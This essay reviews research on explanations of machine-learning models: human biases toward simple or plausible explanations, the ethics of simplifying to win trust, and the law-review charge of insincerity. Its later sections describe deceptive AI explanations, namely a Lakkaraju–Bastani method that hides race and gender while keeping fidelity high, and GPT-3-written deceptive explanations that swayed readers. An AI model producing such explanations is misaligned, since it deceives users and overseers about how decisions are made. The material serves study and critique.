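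The human results are weaker than the consistent improvement Hong and Roth describe for both people and language models. The gain was six points when the altered question included extra facts. When a language model had written the altered question, the change ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Volunteers also predicted first without explanations and then with them, an order that Colin and colleagues criticise because practice alone can improve the later answers.

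The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Hong and Roth also found that a plausible detail in the explanation sometimes drew people away from a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and took the comparison as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous.

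## Whether people rate convincing explanations above accurate ones

Lipton, Herman, and Gilpin and colleagues warned that people may approve of a convincing explanation more than an accurate one, a more serious problem than the overconfidence of Hong and Roth's volunteers. People could do this because they like explanations that are simple or that match their beliefs. They would also have to miss the inaccuracy or not mind it. Most experiments have tested only one of these tendencies at a time, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

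### Simple explanations

Herman had no data on whether judges favour simple explanations, but psychologists had some for explanations of events, though not of models. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked university students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When students were not told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

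Those students may have been right, because having one disease is usually more likely than having two at once. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 610 had the second disease, and 620 had the third. An alien has a 67% chance of having both common diseases and a 7% chance of having the rare one, so the pair is ten times as likely. More than a third of the students who read this version still chose the single disease.

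Across all eight versions, the students' choices roughly followed a rule:

odds of choosing the simple explanation ≈ 4 × (probability of the simple explanation / probability of the complex one)

The students responded to the probabilities, but they started with a fourfold preference for the simple answer. If the pair of diseases is twice as likely as the single disease, the rule multiplies the ratio of 1/2 by four to get odds of 2 to 1, so it predicts that two thirds of students will choose the single disease, even though it is less likely. The fourfold estimate is rough because there were only 18 students per version (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 6).

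In another experiment, students who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common the disease it involved was. But in Lombrozo's last experiment, people gave up the simple explanation when the probabilities clearly favoured the complex one.

Simplicity can be a sensible guide to whether an explanation is true. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss the possibility that people use it to estimate probabilities they do not know. Because diseases are rare, for example, it is reasonable to guess that a patient has one rather than two. This reasoning does not carry over to a neural network, which has millions of parameters however short its explanation is. A reader who prefers the shorter of two explanations of a network because short explanations are usually true would be misapplying a rule that is reasonable in other cases.

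Other experiments found that people preferred more complex explanations. Zemla and colleagues (2017) collected 24 explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer each other's questions about subjects such as history and law. Each of 235 people rated one explanation. Explanations that seemed more complex got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.49), as did those that named more separate causes (0.64). Zemla and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*. Participants read an explanation with one causal mechanism or an explanation that joined two, and they preferred the one with two.

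The two sets of results may differ because the alien's second disease is redundant once one disease accounts for both symptoms, while a second reason for a historical event can add to the explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested this with 544 adults. Their preference for a single cause was strongest when it explained two independent effects, modest when the alternative was two causes that jointly produced one effect, and reversed in another arrangement. *Opponent uses of simplicity and complexity in causal explanation* (2017) found that people preferred simplicity more in physical systems than in social ones, and more in systems where causes always produce their effects than in systems where chance plays a part.

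In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people prefer explanations that are as complex as the events they explain. If so, someone who thinks a neural network is very complicated might distrust a one-line explanation of it.

Studies of model explanations also have mixed results. Participants in Narayanan and colleagues' study rated longer lists of rules lower, but those in Kulesza and colleagues' study had the most trust in the most detailed explanations. The evidence therefore supports a preference for simplicity only in some circumstances.

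Good writing may be a more dependable way to raise an explanation's score. In the Reddit study, how articulate an explanation seemed correlated at 0.79 with its rated quality. Zemla and colleagues point out that articulate people may also be better at explaining, so the correlation does not show that style alone raised the ratings. If it did, the effect would fit Herman's definition of an implicit human cognitive bias, since polishing an explanation's sentences does not make it more accurate.

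### Explanations that match what people know

Herman worried more about people who approve of an explanation because it confirms what they already think. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested this by separately varying how faithful an explanation was and how well it matched expert knowledge. Their participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, imagined they were advising an organisation on whether to adopt various image classifiers.

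For each picture, participants saw the region that a classifier had supposedly relied on and a faithfulness score for this explanation. The score measured local fidelity, as the share (from 0 to 1) of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation and the model produced the same or similar output. The highlighted region was either the one an expert would examine or an irrelevant one, and the score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Han and colleagues invented the models, drew the highlights, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it).

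In two of the three tasks, Han and colleagues made participants experts by teaching them. They taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females, and they taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. The third task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and for this they taught nobody and relied on the doctors' training. The doctors were therefore laypeople in one task and experts in the other two, so general differences between doctors and students cannot easily account for the results.

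The table shows how many points trust rose when the highlights matched expert knowledge, and how many it rose when the faithfulness score was high. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Group and task | Matching highlights, high score | Matching highlights, low score | High score, matching highlights | High score, irrelevant highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | | | | |
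| Students, butterfly sex | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, butterfly species | 1.63* | 1.47* | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Doctors, butterfly species | 1.25* | 0.95* | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| **Laypeople** | | | | |
| Doctors, butterfly sex | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Matching highlights raised the experts' trust in all eight comparisons. (The paper prints its threshold for significance as 0.0001, but the formula it gives, 0.05/36, comes to about 0.0014, and the asterisks follow that figure.)

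Han and colleagues see this as a cognitive bias, but some of it is good judgement. If a faithful explanation highlights the wrong part of the chest, the model is relying on the wrong area, and a doctor should reject it. An explanation with a score as low as 0.05, however, reveals almost nothing about the model, so the position of its highlights should not affect trust. Yet the doctors trusted the model 1.11 points more when the highlights fell in the right place, 61% of the effect seen with a high score. In the other expert groups, 70% to 90% of the effect remained. These percentages come from the group averages, and the paper does not test them, but they suggest that experts discounted unreliable explanations far too little.

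The experts did this even though they could see the score. One doctor reported caring more about the heat maps than "any F value stats". This is a problem for Herman's proposal that researchers compute how much fidelity an explanation loses when they adapt it to its users. The number would help other researchers compare methods, but expert users may ignore it.

The evidence about laypeople is weaker. Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four comparisons was significant, and the students hardly responded to the faithfulness score when they looked at X-rays. They also describe this focus on faithfulness as correct. Checking an explanation's faithfulness before using it is sensible, but a high score is not itself a reason to recommend the model. A faithful explanation can show that a model is bad, and a layperson who cannot judge the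 highlights will not know when it does.

Participants rated the models, not the explanations, so the study does not show that experts would rate a plausible but unfaithful explanation more highly. The scores were also extreme, and the groups were small. But the study varied faithfulness and plausibility independently, so it tests Herman's main worry more directly than the experiments on simplicity do.

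### Noticing that an explanation is wrong

In practice, unfaithful explanations rarely come with a low score, such as 0.05, to identify them. Adebayo and colleagues' tests on randomised networks had already shown that a saliency map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. People with technical training might still notice when an explanation misdescribes a model.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular tools. One, SHAP, is a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features. The other builds generalized additive models, which people can read directly because the models add up a separate curve for each feature.

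Kaur and colleagues first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. They had planted errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 data scientists noticed something odd about age, and on average they spotted 2.5 of six problems. Yet they were fairly confident that the explanations were reasonable, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale. One said of the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

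That explanation was accurate, because the model did treat 38-year-olds differently. The participant mistakenly accepted an odd model because the explanation presented its behaviour clearly. This is a form of over-trust, but it does not show that people fail to recognise inaccurate explanations.

A survey by Kaur and colleagues of 197 people with machine-learning experience comes closer to testing this. Some participants saw normal charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features that contributed least appeared to be the most important. The rearranged charts misrepresented the model, and they also looked less sensible because irrelevant features seemed to determine a person's income.

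Participants who saw the false charts were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as participants who saw the true ones, but significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong and blamed the model.

This result does not quite fit the warnings. The false charts should have scored lower whether people rated explanations by accuracy or by plausibility, but the ratings seem to have followed neither. With about 50 people in each of the four groups, the survey could have missed a small difference, but the manipulation was drastic enough that careful judges should have rated the false charts much lower.

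Many participants could not judge the charts because they did not understand them. At most 5.6% could accurately say what the score represented on any of the three kinds of chart. About two thirds rated the model as ready for use, and ratings did not differ significantly between true and false charts. One participant who saw false charts made up a story to fit them, saying that a college education, a private-sector job, being married and being white pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

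People who had used machine learning for longer were slightly less confident in the explanations (a correlation of −0.17) and in the model (−0.27). These correlations are weak, and Kaur and colleagues had not planned the analysis, but they suggest that experience with models may make people more sceptical. In Han and colleagues' study, by contrast, knowledge of lungs or butterflies made people more willing to trust an explanation that matched what they knew. A hospital that asks only doctors to judge explanations may therefore be choosing the experts most prone to Herman's bias.

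#### Placebo explanations

Another way to test people's judgement is to give them an explanation with no content. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 Mechanical Turk workers to compare pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices. They trained one model in each pair on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, where the first was more accurate. Participants saw bar charts of the features each model relied on and chose the model they thought would perform better. Some instead saw a placebo chart of randomly generated feature importances.

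| Explanation | Correct with 19 features | Correct with 27 features | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The random charts should have led to 50% correct answers. Dinu and colleagues suspect that some participants ignored them and chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown. This would have been correct for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which is very close to the placebo results. 60% is therefore a better baseline than 50% for SHAP's 69.5%.

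Ridge and lasso regression are two ways of fitting a weighted sum of features. The charts for these models showed the models' own weights, so they were faithful by construction. But overall they helped people no more than a placebo of random numbers did, and with 27 features, people who saw the ridge charts did worse than people who saw the placebo. Dinu and colleagues also varied the number of features shown from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that showing fewer helped.

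The experiment measured how well people chose, not whether they approved of the explanations, so it does not show that people like meaningless explanations as much as real ones. But it weakens one reason for expecting people to rate faithful explanations higher. If a faithful chart does not help people make better choices, they get little feedback that could teach them to prefer it to an unfaithful one.

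#### Explanations of wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies of explanations for image classifiers, each with 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. They compared four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of a picture to similar patches from the training pictures. All except Grad-CAM, which is post-hoc, are built into the model.

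In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues left out the names of the predicted classes so that participants had to rely on the explanation.

| Method and pictures | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
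| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, varied objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, varied objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants believed 60% of the wrong predictions and 71% of the correct ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for a claim one already believes. But they had no comparison group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a class name nor an explanation would have given participants nothing to judge. Participants may have assumed from the start that most predictions were correct, and the explanations may have made little difference in either direction.

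The result also concerns wrong predictions rather than unfaithful explanations. If a model mistakes one bird for another because both have yellow wings, a map that highlights the wings is faithful and may well look convincing. Someone who accepts the prediction has learned how the model works but is wrong about the bird. The 60% is therefore evidence that explanations do not reliably expose mistakes, not that people prefer inaccurate explanations.

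In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly for 71% of the birds that the model had classified correctly, but for only 26% of those it had misclassified, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Part of this drop is expected, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken model would not necessarily point to the right answer.

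Kim and colleagues therefore also asked participants which of the four classes the model had chosen. BagNet's explanation contains the answer, since the model always chooses the class with the most strongly coloured map. Participants identified that class only 50% of the time when the model was right about the bird and 30% when it was wrong. The four maps may have looked too similar. ProtoTree's explanations, which are also built into the model, show which patches it treats as similar, but its similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's own ratings (0.06). Such an explanation can mislead a reader who takes "similar" in its ordinary sense, even if it faithfully describes the model's process.

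The participants still valued explanations. When Kim and colleagues asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead, participants required on average 6.2% more accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9% more for high-risk ones, so they were willing to give up the most accuracy for explanations where mistakes would do the most harm. They also rated their own understanding of the methods at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it, lowering this to 3.5 only after seeing their scores. A researcher who collected only ratings would have formed a much better impression of the four methods than one who measured performance.

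Telling participants what a picture showed slightly reduced their success at choosing the right explanation when the pictures were of varied objects, which fits Herman's concern about prior beliefs. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants then favoured maps that covered the object neatly, whether or not the maps came from the right class.

### Text explanations from language models

A written explanation is easier to read than a heat map, so people may be better at judging it. In *Grounded but Misleading*, An, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of why a message might be a scam. A classifier detected the scam, and a post-hoc method identified the words that most influenced the classifier. GPT-5.2 then wrote explanations that cited these words, some using them to support the warning and others explaining them away. For a message about a suspended bank account, an accurate version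 said that urgency and requests for verification are common phishing tactics, while a misleading one said that the message might reflect a routine security procedure.

A third kind of explanation used only the message, without the classifier's words. Twenty-eight people gave 252 sets of ratings on five-point scales, and some of the average scores were as follows.

| Quality | Accurate, uses classifier's words | Misleading, uses classifier's words | Supports warning, without classifier's words |
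|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.27 | 3.00 | 4.16 |
| Appropriateness | 4.14 | 3.22 | 4.13 |
| Grounding in evidence | 3.89 | 3.66 | 3.96 |
| Reasoning | 3.92 | 3.14 | 4.09 |

An and colleagues found that people rated the misleading explanations lower. Comparing each participant's own ratings, they found statistically significant drops of 1.41 points in helpfulness and 1.08 in appropriateness. The misleading explanations were fluent and cited real evidence, so the lower ratings go against the warnings that human evaluation rewards persuasion over accuracy.

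However, the experiment made the inaccuracy easy to notice. Participants could read the message, and helpfulness was defined as how well the explanation helped someone understand why the message was risky, which revealed that it was. Someone who received the message at home would not know that, and might find the same explanation reassuring. The paper also describes the assignment of messages in two ways. Under one of them, the accurate and misleading explanations covered different messages, which could account for some of the difference.

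An and colleagues emphasise that the score for grounding fell by only 0.39 points, which was not significant, and they call this a "grounding illusion". The name seems too strong. Participants rated whether the explanation referred to specific cues in the message. The misleading explanations did, so participants who gave them a high score were right. The result is a good reason not to use grounding as a measure of overall quality, but it is weak evidence that people were deceived.

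The comparison with explanations that did not draw on the classifier's words is more relevant to faithfulness. GPT-5.2 wrote these without information about which words had influenced the classifier, so they could describe its process correctly only by luck or because the important words were obvious. People rated them about as highly as the explanations based on the classifier's actual evidence. An and colleagues did not measure how faithful either kind was and report no test of the difference in ratings. Still, similar ratings are what one would expect if people can judge whether a warning makes sense but cannot see where its reasons came from. Ehsan and colleagues' Frogger network, which explained moves without access to the agent's reasons, benefited from the same limitation.

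Developers could try to avoid human bias by using language models as judges. An and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both marked down misleading explanations that used the classifier's words much more than people did. GPT-5.4's average helpfulness score fell from 4.89 to 1.00. But when the misleading explanations did not draw on those words, GPT-5.4 gave them 3.89 and Gemini gave them 4.22, while people gave them 2.68. Each model average covers at most nine explanations, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere. The results suggest that replacing people with a language model changes which explanations are selected, but may not make the selection more accurate.

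### From individual ratings to a whole field

A direct test of the warnings' premise has to vary or measure an explanation's accuracy and also record people's approval. Han et al. and Kaur et al. both did this, although Han et al. recorded approval only of the model, not of the explanation. An et al. varied whether an explanation supported the classifier's verdict, but not whether it described how the classifier had reached it. The experiments with placebos and wrong predictions measured choices or belief, not approval, and the psychology experiments did not involve models.

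The direct tests also used explanations that researchers had falsified. Herman's argument is about real methods. If it is right, the methods people like best will tend to be less accurate than researchers assume. Testing this would require comparing people's ratings of many published methods with measurements of the methods' faithfulness. Colin and colleagues came close in a study of six methods, but they compared a computed test of faithfulness with usefulness rather than approval.

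The two direct tests suggest different outcomes if researchers were to select explanation methods by rating. Kaur and colleagues' participants rated true and false explanations about equally. If all judges did this, a misleading method would be as likely to be selected as a faithful one, so selection would not change accuracy on average. Han and colleagues' experts trusted a model more whenever the highlights matched their knowledge, even when the explanation was nearly worthless. Experts like these would favour methods that produce plausible highlights, and selection would lower accuracy if those methods were less accurate than the alternatives.

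Neither study followed a field over time, so neither shows that this has happened, but Han and colleagues mention practices that could cause it. The papers that introduced SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, two popular saliency-map methods, argued for them partly by showing that their maps looked cleaner than those of other methods. Some medical researchers have scored explanations by how well the features they mark match those experts consider important, without first checking faithfulness. Such a score rewards agreement with experts even if no expert rates the explanations.

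A method's popularity may also keep its users from questioning it. In Kaur and colleagues' study, several data scientists trusted SHAP or the other tool because it was publicly available and widely used. One who did not fully understand SHAP's numbers assumed the tool displayed them for a reason, and another said a public tool "must be doing something right".

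## Whether it is unethical to simplify an explanation to gain trust

If people often fail to notice that an explanation is misleading, they have to rely on the honesty of whoever gives it to them. In 2017, Herman asked, "When is it unethical to manipulate an explanation to better persuade users?" Herman also raised the ethical question of how to balance transparency against the wish for explanations that people can understand. Herman did not say when persuasion becomes unethical.

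Gilpin and colleagues repeated both questions in 2018 and answered the first. They called it "fundamentally unethical" to simplify the description of a complex system "in order to increase trust" when users cannot understand where the description falls short. They thought it worse if someone has optimised the explanation to hide undesirable attributes of the system. They also wrote that users may "justifiably" draw dangerous conclusions from such explanations, so they do not blame users who reason well from a misleading explanation and end up wrong.

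### What the charge covers

Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to present a description that meets three conditions: it is simplified, it is meant to raise trust, and users cannot understand its limits. They give no examples, but hypothetical examples of a doctor and the lender show what each condition excludes.

Suppose a hospital's program uses 40 measurements to decide whether to recommend a heart scan, and a doctor tells a patient that it recommended one because of her age and blood pressure. Gilpin and colleagues' charge of unethical simplification does not apply if the doctor only wants her to know which measurements mattered most, because the purpose is not to increase trust. It also does not apply if the doctor wants to reassure her but adds that the program used 38 other measurements and that lower blood pressure might not have changed the recommendation. It does apply if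 the doctor leaves this out so that she will trust the program. If the program also uses the amount her insurer will pay, and the hospital chose the wording to hide that, the hospital has done what Gilpin and colleagues consider worse.

The condition that users cannot understand a simplification's limits is loosely worded. Taken literally, it excludes a patient who would have understood the caveat if the doctor had mentioned it. Gilpin and colleagues presumably meant to include her, since she faces the same risk. The condition also seems too broad. A doctor might try to win a frightened four-year-old's trust by saying that a medicine will fight the bad germs. The child cannot understand the limits of this simplification, yet few people would call it unethical. The medicine works, and the child's parents can ask harder questions on her behalf. The charge that a simplification is unethical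 is therefore more convincing when nobody who understands its limits can check the explanation for the user.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both high income and low debt. It refuses an applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor, and sends her a letter saying that her income is too low. If she finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the lender will refuse her again because of her debts. The letter is misleading, but the lender may not have written it to gain her trust. US credit laws require lenders to state the "principal reasons" for their decisions. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that such explanations highlight the features deemed most relevant and withhold others. A lender that writes the letter only to comply with the law can't be accused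 of simplifying to gain trust, but the applicant is no better off.

### Intention, effect and deserved trust

The words "in order to increase trust" describe an intention, but Gilpin and colleagues call the practice unethical because of an effect, that users may reach dangerous conclusions. The effect can occur without the intention because, as Lipton warned, people can produce misleading explanations without meaning to.

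The charge requires only an intention to raise trust, not an intention to deceive. A team that keeps whichever explanation method gets the highest trust ratings has that intention, even if everyone on it believes the explanations are accurate. A team that keeps the method users find easiest to understand does not, though it may choose the same method and mislead users in the same way. It makes more sense to judge the explanation by its effects and the people by what they intended and knew. By that standard, both teams should find out what their explanations leave out. A team that knew its users would draw false conclusions deserves more blame than one that had no reason to suspect it.

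A hospital might object that its model is good and that patients who distrust it get worse care, so a reassuring explanation helps them. The charge makes no exception for trust that a system deserves. One way to defend this is to ask whether the explanation is evidence that the model is sound. By Bayes' rule, a patient who sees a reassuring explanation should update her beliefs as follows:

odds that the model is sound = prior odds × P(explanation | sound) / P(explanation | unsound)

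Suppose that half of all models are sound, and that developers produce equally reassuring explanations for 90% of the sound models and 90% of the unsound ones. A patient who reads one of these explanations has no reason to trust the model more, because the odds that it is sound are still 1 to 1. If developers could produce them for only 30% of the unsound models, the odds would rise to 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the model is sound. A hospital that would have reassured its patients whether or not its model was sound has given them no evidence. Their trust may be correct, but they would have trusted an unsound model just as readily. If the hospital knows that its model is good, it can tell them how it knows, for example by publishing the model's record of correct diagnoses.

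This argument also helps to reconcile the charge with another statement in the same paper. Gilpin and colleagues write that explainable models should be able to summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, "gain the trust of users, or produce insights" about causes. Because of the "or", a model that only gained users' trust would seem to count as explainable. But they also want explanations to stand up to questions and audits, which should be harder if the model is bad. Seeking trust through explanations that people can check is compatible with the charge.

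Gilpin and colleagues' classification of methods is harder to reconcile with their ethical objection. One category, which includes surrogate models and saliency maps, consists of explanations that are "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes" but can answer demands for explanation and build trust. They do not repeat the objection here, although users may be unable to understand the limits of such explanations. Researchers may admit those limits in their papers, but patients and loan applicants do not usually read those papers. The paper is therefore consistent only if whoever uses these methods tells users about the limits.

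### Approximations and their limits

Scientists and engineers also use simplified models, usually without anyone accusing them of dishonesty. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that most explanations of machine-learning models resemble these scientific models more than they resemble everyday explanations, and they cite the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful. Newton's physics breaks down at very large and very small scales, but it remains useful for much engineering because engineers know where it fails. For example, they allow for general relativity in satellite navigation, which would otherwise be too inaccurate.

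They borrow three terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse to describe what a user needs to know. Positive analogies are respects in which a model matches the thing it represents, negative analogies are respects in which it does not, and neutral analogies are respects in which nobody knows whether it does. For example, the rule "the model approves if income is high" has a positive analogy with the lender's model for applicants with low debt and no guarantor, because the two always agree on them. It has a negative analogy for applicants with a guarantor, whose income the model ignores. If nobody has tested the rule on business loans, that analogy is neutral. An applicant who knows only the rule cannot tell which of these cases applies to her.

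Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that approximations can be very useful to experts who understand the limits of these approximations, but find their usefulness to others "highly questionable". They also complain that researchers generally avoid testing where their approximations fail.

Some limits are hard to convey even when a company discloses them. To measure how much one part of a picture matters to a model, a method has to replace that part with something else. If the replacement is grey, grey areas of the picture appear to have no effect. A blurred copy keeps the colours but loses the texture, so the model appears to use only fine texture and ignore colour. A company could state which replacement it used, but few users would know how to adjust for it.

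Mittelstadt and colleagues want people affected by a decision to know which cases an approximation covers, why the developers chose those cases and how robust the approximation is. They also recommend contrastive explanations, which say what would have led to a different outcome. A program can compute these exactly, so "you would have been approved with a guarantor" is a true statement about a lender's model, not an approximation of it.

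True statements can still manipulate people, because whoever gives the explanation chooses which one to give. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that malicious explainers could use this choice to discourage people from contesting decisions, especially when the explanation is meant to foster trust or understanding. Suppose that a lender's model penalises both high debts and certain surnames. The lender could hide the surname penalty without saying anything false, by telling each refused applicant only how much less debt she would have needed.

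### The charge of insincerity

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, a law review article, Babic and Cohen (2023) object to post-hoc explanations in general. They call methods such as LIME and SHAP "insincere-by-design" because these methods find a reason that fits a decision, which may not be the reason that produced it. They do not attribute intentions to an algorithm.

Babic and Cohen compare such methods to a judge's clerk. A defendant refused parole asks the clerk why. The clerk sees from that morning's decisions that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, which this defendant had not. The clerk gives this as the reason without believing that diplomas influenced the judge. The defendant might then study for a diploma that makes no difference, and campaigners might challenge the judge over the wrong issue. Babic and Cohen call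 this kind of explanation a "moral sedative". They think an honest clerk would say that nobody knows why the judge refused parole, but that several grounds could justify the decision and a diploma might have helped.

The comparison suits surrogate models fitted to past decisions better than it suits LIME. Babic and Cohen say that explanation algorithms could not distinguish the diploma from a coincidence, such as every successful defendant wearing a blue T-shirt. But LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input, which gives some evidence about what affects the decision. It is as if the clerk could bring the same defendant back in a different shirt and see whether the judge changed her mind.

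Babic and Cohen also find it insincere that LIME gives different explanations to different people. In their example, a law school uses a neural network to select students and explains each decision with a simple formula. The formula that explains one applicant's result gives the wrong result for another, so applicants who compare formulas will find that the school has given them different rules. But different explanations need not conflict. The invented lender can truthfully tell one applicant that she needs a higher income and another that he needs lower debts, because each fails a different part of the same rule. The lender would mislead them only if it presented either statement as its general policy.

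Babic and Cohen say the law school could answer truthfully by explaining that the formula is a linear approximation and the school's "best simplifying guess", not the formula it used. This suggests that the insincerity comes from how an institution presents an explanation, and that the institution can avoid it. The formula would still be inaccurate, though. In their example, an applicant who scored 175 on the admission test would infer from one approximation that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, when she needs at least 3.4.

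The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield defends a different standard, which Babic and Cohen discuss. In her view, people want to know whether their community's rules justify a decision, and a justification need not be the actual cause of the decision. A bank with an opaque model could therefore cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score.

Babic and Cohen reply that people need the actual reason to plan. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between the planes had grown too large. Both are good reasons to slow down, but if the follower believes the false one, he may not slow down in the next cloud and the planes may collide. A legitimate reason can also conceal discrimination. If a judge cites a lack of remorse only when sentencing Black defendants, each sentence may look justified, and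 only the pattern across cases reveals the bias.

Babic and Cohen accept that courts tolerate stated reasons because judges may not know their own motives. Developers have more choice, since they can build readable models whose reasons are available. Babic and Cohen would not require such models everywhere, because some are less accurate, but they tentatively suggest banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake. Nicholson Price, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2025, extended its concern to chatbots, which users can ask to explain their own answers. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu have since asked what to do if post-hoc explanations do not work and readable models cannot handle enough kinds of data.

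### Experiments with misleading explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how easily someone could mislead people who know a subject. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail, with 37 features for each. They first asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which features a model should and should not use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

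Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model the students should distrust. It used race and gender, ignored the two features the students wanted, and correctly classified 83% of defendants in held-out data as risky or not. The model was a short set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some participants and test whether they trusted it.

To explain the model, they adapted an earlier method that searches for a readable set of rules with high fidelity. For the most misleading version, they removed every rule that mentioned race or gender from the search and looked for the rule set R with the highest value of

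λ₁ × readability(R) + λ₂ × fidelity(R) + λ₃ × (number of wanted features in R)

This condenses their formula, which divides readability into several parts. The λs are weights. The last term rewards an explanation for including what users expect, whether or not the model uses it. The method is close to Herman's proposal to put users' expectations into the objective, but its purpose is to mislead users.

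Forty-one of the students then took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
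| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between about 10% and 70% or more is very large. Participants' comments also suggested that their trust depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender. They had been asked earlier which features a model should avoid, so they may have looked for such features more carefully than other users would.

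Measuring fidelity would not have exposed the deception. The most misleading explanation matched the model's decisions only 0.7 percentage points less often than the version that included race and gender, because other features contained much of the same information. In Herman's terms, it was much more persuasive with very little loss of fidelity.

A company might remove race and gender from its explanations because it considers them sensitive, without wanting to hide discrimination. The result for the explanation with neither pair of features suggests that this could mislead users almost as badly as a deliberate attempt.

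Disclosure did not prevent the effect either. Lakkaraju and Bastani had truthfully told participants that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but participants seem not to have realised that a model could use race when its explanation did not mention it. A general warning is therefore not enough to show that users understand an explanation's limits. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. This fits Gilpin and colleagues' view that explanations should stand up to questions, though six people are too few to establish it.

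Language models make misleading explanations much easier to produce. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used GPT-3 to write honest and deceptive explanations of why news headlines and trivia statements were true or false (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, 2024). Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then change their ratings.

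A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Participants who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less susceptible. Deceptive explanations of false headlines were less persuasive when their conclusions did not follow logically, so participants paid some attention to the content.

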